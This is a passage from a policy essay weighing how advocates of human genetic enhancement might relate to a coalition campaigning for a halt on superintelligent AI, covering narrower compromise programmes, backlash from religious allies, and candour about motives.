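A ban passed during those years would be hard to lift. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen argues that a society can permit a genetic technology and restrict it later if things go wrong, but if it bans the technology, it never learns how permission would have turned out. He is right that permission produces evidence a ban would prevent, though later restrictions would come too late for any children the technology had harmed. Yandle also thought existing rules were difficult to reform, because they result from hard-won political bargains. He expected change to come mostly from outside shocks, as when satellites and microwave links undermined AT&T's telephone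 monopoly. A clearly safe way to edit embryos might be such a shock.

The halt might become just as hard to end. After 33 years, many people would have careers that depended on it, which would give them reason to defend it even if researchers had made AI safe. People who had joined the coalition because they thought advanced AI degraded human life would not want a safe version either. Anyone who postpones the argument about enhancement is probably also postponing an argument about ending the halt.

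Work on enhancement can continue while the halt is still under debate. Clinics can go on selecting embryos, and laboratories can go on studying editing. Only the attempt to change the law on editing has to wait, so in practice putting AI restraint first works well with running separate campaigns.

### Would a narrower programme lower the opposition?

Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. "Human enhancement" is an abstraction, so its advocates could offer opponents a more limited programme.

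| Programme | Objections it might ease | Effect on intelligence | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult treatments that use no embryos | Embryos are persons; a child is a gift | Gives up the genetic methods that advocates consider most promising | Unknown wait for a method, but no wait for children to grow up |
| Disease prevention first | Editing is acceptable only as medicine | Gives up almost all of it at first | Delays enhancement until lawmakers allow more |
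| Equal access | Enhancement would create a genetic upper class | Gives up nothing for each child | Delays enhancement if it has to wait for public money |

When a reader of *New cause area* suggested also working on methods for adults, Benson-Tilsen agreed enthusiastically, but he called the possible methods speculative, hard to speed up and in some cases dangerous. His example was a drug that might make an adult brain more flexible by removing the protein nets around certain brain cells. Experimenters could try it on people and hope that it didn't "completely scramble their mind", or try it on chimpanzees, whose performance would be weak evidence about its effect on original thinking in humans.

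Adult methods have a big advantage in time. An adult treatment could take 20 years longer to develop than embryo editing and still help equally soon, because working researchers could use it at once. Those researchers would also have already chosen to study alignment, whereas a child born from an edited embryo might never do so. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggested that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster than genetic methods. Another thought that even 20 or 30 extra IQ points on average might significantly improve how well people handle problems such as alignment.

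An adult programme therefore wouldn't necessarily take longer, but it seems less likely to produce a large gain, since Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* calls genetic methods probably the best way to get one. It is still the easiest compromise to offer religious allies, because it avoids their objections about embryos and children.

A campaign for disease prevention has a better chance of changing the law on editing. The reader of *New cause area* who advised starting with less controversial uses warned that demanding everything at once risked an "all-or-nothing" rejection. The reader pointed out that genetically modified crops are banned or hated in many places despite good evidence that they are safe. In the invented legislature, a bill to allow editing only for serious disease would need votes from 14 of the 54 members who want enhancement banned. That seems achievable, since many Americans accept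 editing only as medicine.

Those 14 members would want a guarantee that medical editing would not lead to enhancement, and the obvious guarantee is a permanent ban on non-medical editing. Advocates who accepted the compromise could replace a block that Congress must renew every year with a permanent law against the one use that matters to their plan.

Preventing disease would raise intelligence only slightly. Some gene variants influence both, and geneticists measure the overlap with a genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Benson-Tilsen quotes a 2018 study of 269,867 people that found a correlation of −0.21 between intelligence and schizophrenia. If half the variation in IQ is genetic, the genetic part has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points. Lowering a child's genetic risk of schizophrenia by a full standard deviation, which is far more than today's embryo scores allow,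 would then raise the child's IQ by 0.21 × 10.6, or about 2 points, on average.

Equal access has a different drawback, which is that legislators would have to vote to fund it, whereas a private market needs no vote. At about $40,000 a couple, offering IVF and screening to the parents of 1 per cent of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year would cost about $1.4 billion annually. The government could afford that. Public funding might reassure critics on the left while angering religious conservatives, who would be paying for something they thought wrong.

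A philanthropist could pay instead. One reader of *New cause area* imagined a charity that would offer parents free cognitive enhancement for their child if they also accepted a "moral" upgrade, such as greater empathy. The reader conceded that it was unclear who should define moral improvement. The charity would probably frighten more people than it reassured, because a rich donor would be shaping poor children's characters.

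### Does a "pro-human" campaign strengthen opposition to enhancement?

Supporters of enhancement who campaign against AI may be helping their opponents, because some of their allies trace the danger of AI to transhumanism. The Seventh-day Adventist Church's *God, Humanity and AI* names transhumanism as the chief of the "extremely unrepresentative beliefs" behind the pursuit of human-level AI. WORLD reports that Hawley was far from the only speaker to denounce transhumanism at the National Conservatism Conference. People who come to believe that AI is the work of transhumanists will probably also distrust anyone who offers to help them have more intelligent children.

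Political conflict can make this worse. Weible and Nohrstedt describe a "devil shift", in which people exaggerate their opponents' power and malice. This exaggeration helps allies stick together, but it can also turn them against people on their own side. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller posted a speech he had given at the same conference (geoffreymiller, 2025, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*). One reader, Kaj Sotala, had expected to applaud an attempt to find common ground with conservatives, but complained that much of the speech demonised everyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community.

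Campaigners can also reuse an alliance, as some conservative Christians and feminists did when they opposed human cloning and then California's stem cell measure.

On the other hand, the AI campaign seems unlikely to make the public much more hostile to enhancement. Large majorities already rejected gene editing for intelligence in 2018, before most people had heard of superintelligence. Campaigners also have limited time, so a bishop who works on AI has less time to campaign against fertility clinics. Supporters of enhancement could also call themselves pro-human, since they want people to make the discoveries that AI companies expect from machines.

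The campaign probably changes few people's opinions about enhancement, but it may make some people care more about the issue. That could matter a great deal when six votes decide whether a ban passes. Pollsters could test this by telling half their respondents that AI may escape human control and the other half that Silicon Valley wants to remake humanity, then asking everyone whether to ban intelligence scores for embryos. If the second message raised support for a ban, supporters of enhancement would have good reason to keep that message out of any campaign they joined.

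### Does silence about enhancement cost allies' trust?

People can work together on one issue without discussing every other one. A teachers' union doesn't ask its members what they think of IVF, and someone who campaigns against superintelligence without mentioning embryos isn't misleading anyone about superintelligence. Raising enhancement at every meeting could break up the coalition the halt depends on, and could damage allies who have nothing to do with the idea.

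Enhancement is relevant to the halt, though, because it is how the plan's advocates would prefer to end it. A bishop might sign a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, then learn that the people who recruited him hope those scientists will be genetically enhanced. He could reasonably feel used and wonder what else they had not told him.

Benson-Tilsen writes in *New cause area* that his public account of his motives should be truthful, open and clear, and that his practical aims should have definite limits that he could commit to. One reader agreed with his plan to emphasise children's health and happiness in public, because most people don't take the risk of extinction from AI very seriously. That makes health the more persuasive argument, so an advocate who wants to be honest should take particular care to also mention the aim of reducing AI risk.

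Advocates of enhancement can be open about their views without making them part of the AI campaign. They can publish under their own names, tell the organisers what they think before joining, and leave the subject out of the coalition's leaflets. Some groups may then refuse to work with them, but those groups would probably have left anyway, and been angrier, if they had found out later.

The plan's advocates have published their views, so secrecy is hardly possible. An AI company that wanted to split the alliance could send those writings to every church in it. The writings would do much less harm if the churches had already heard about enhancement from the advocates themselves.
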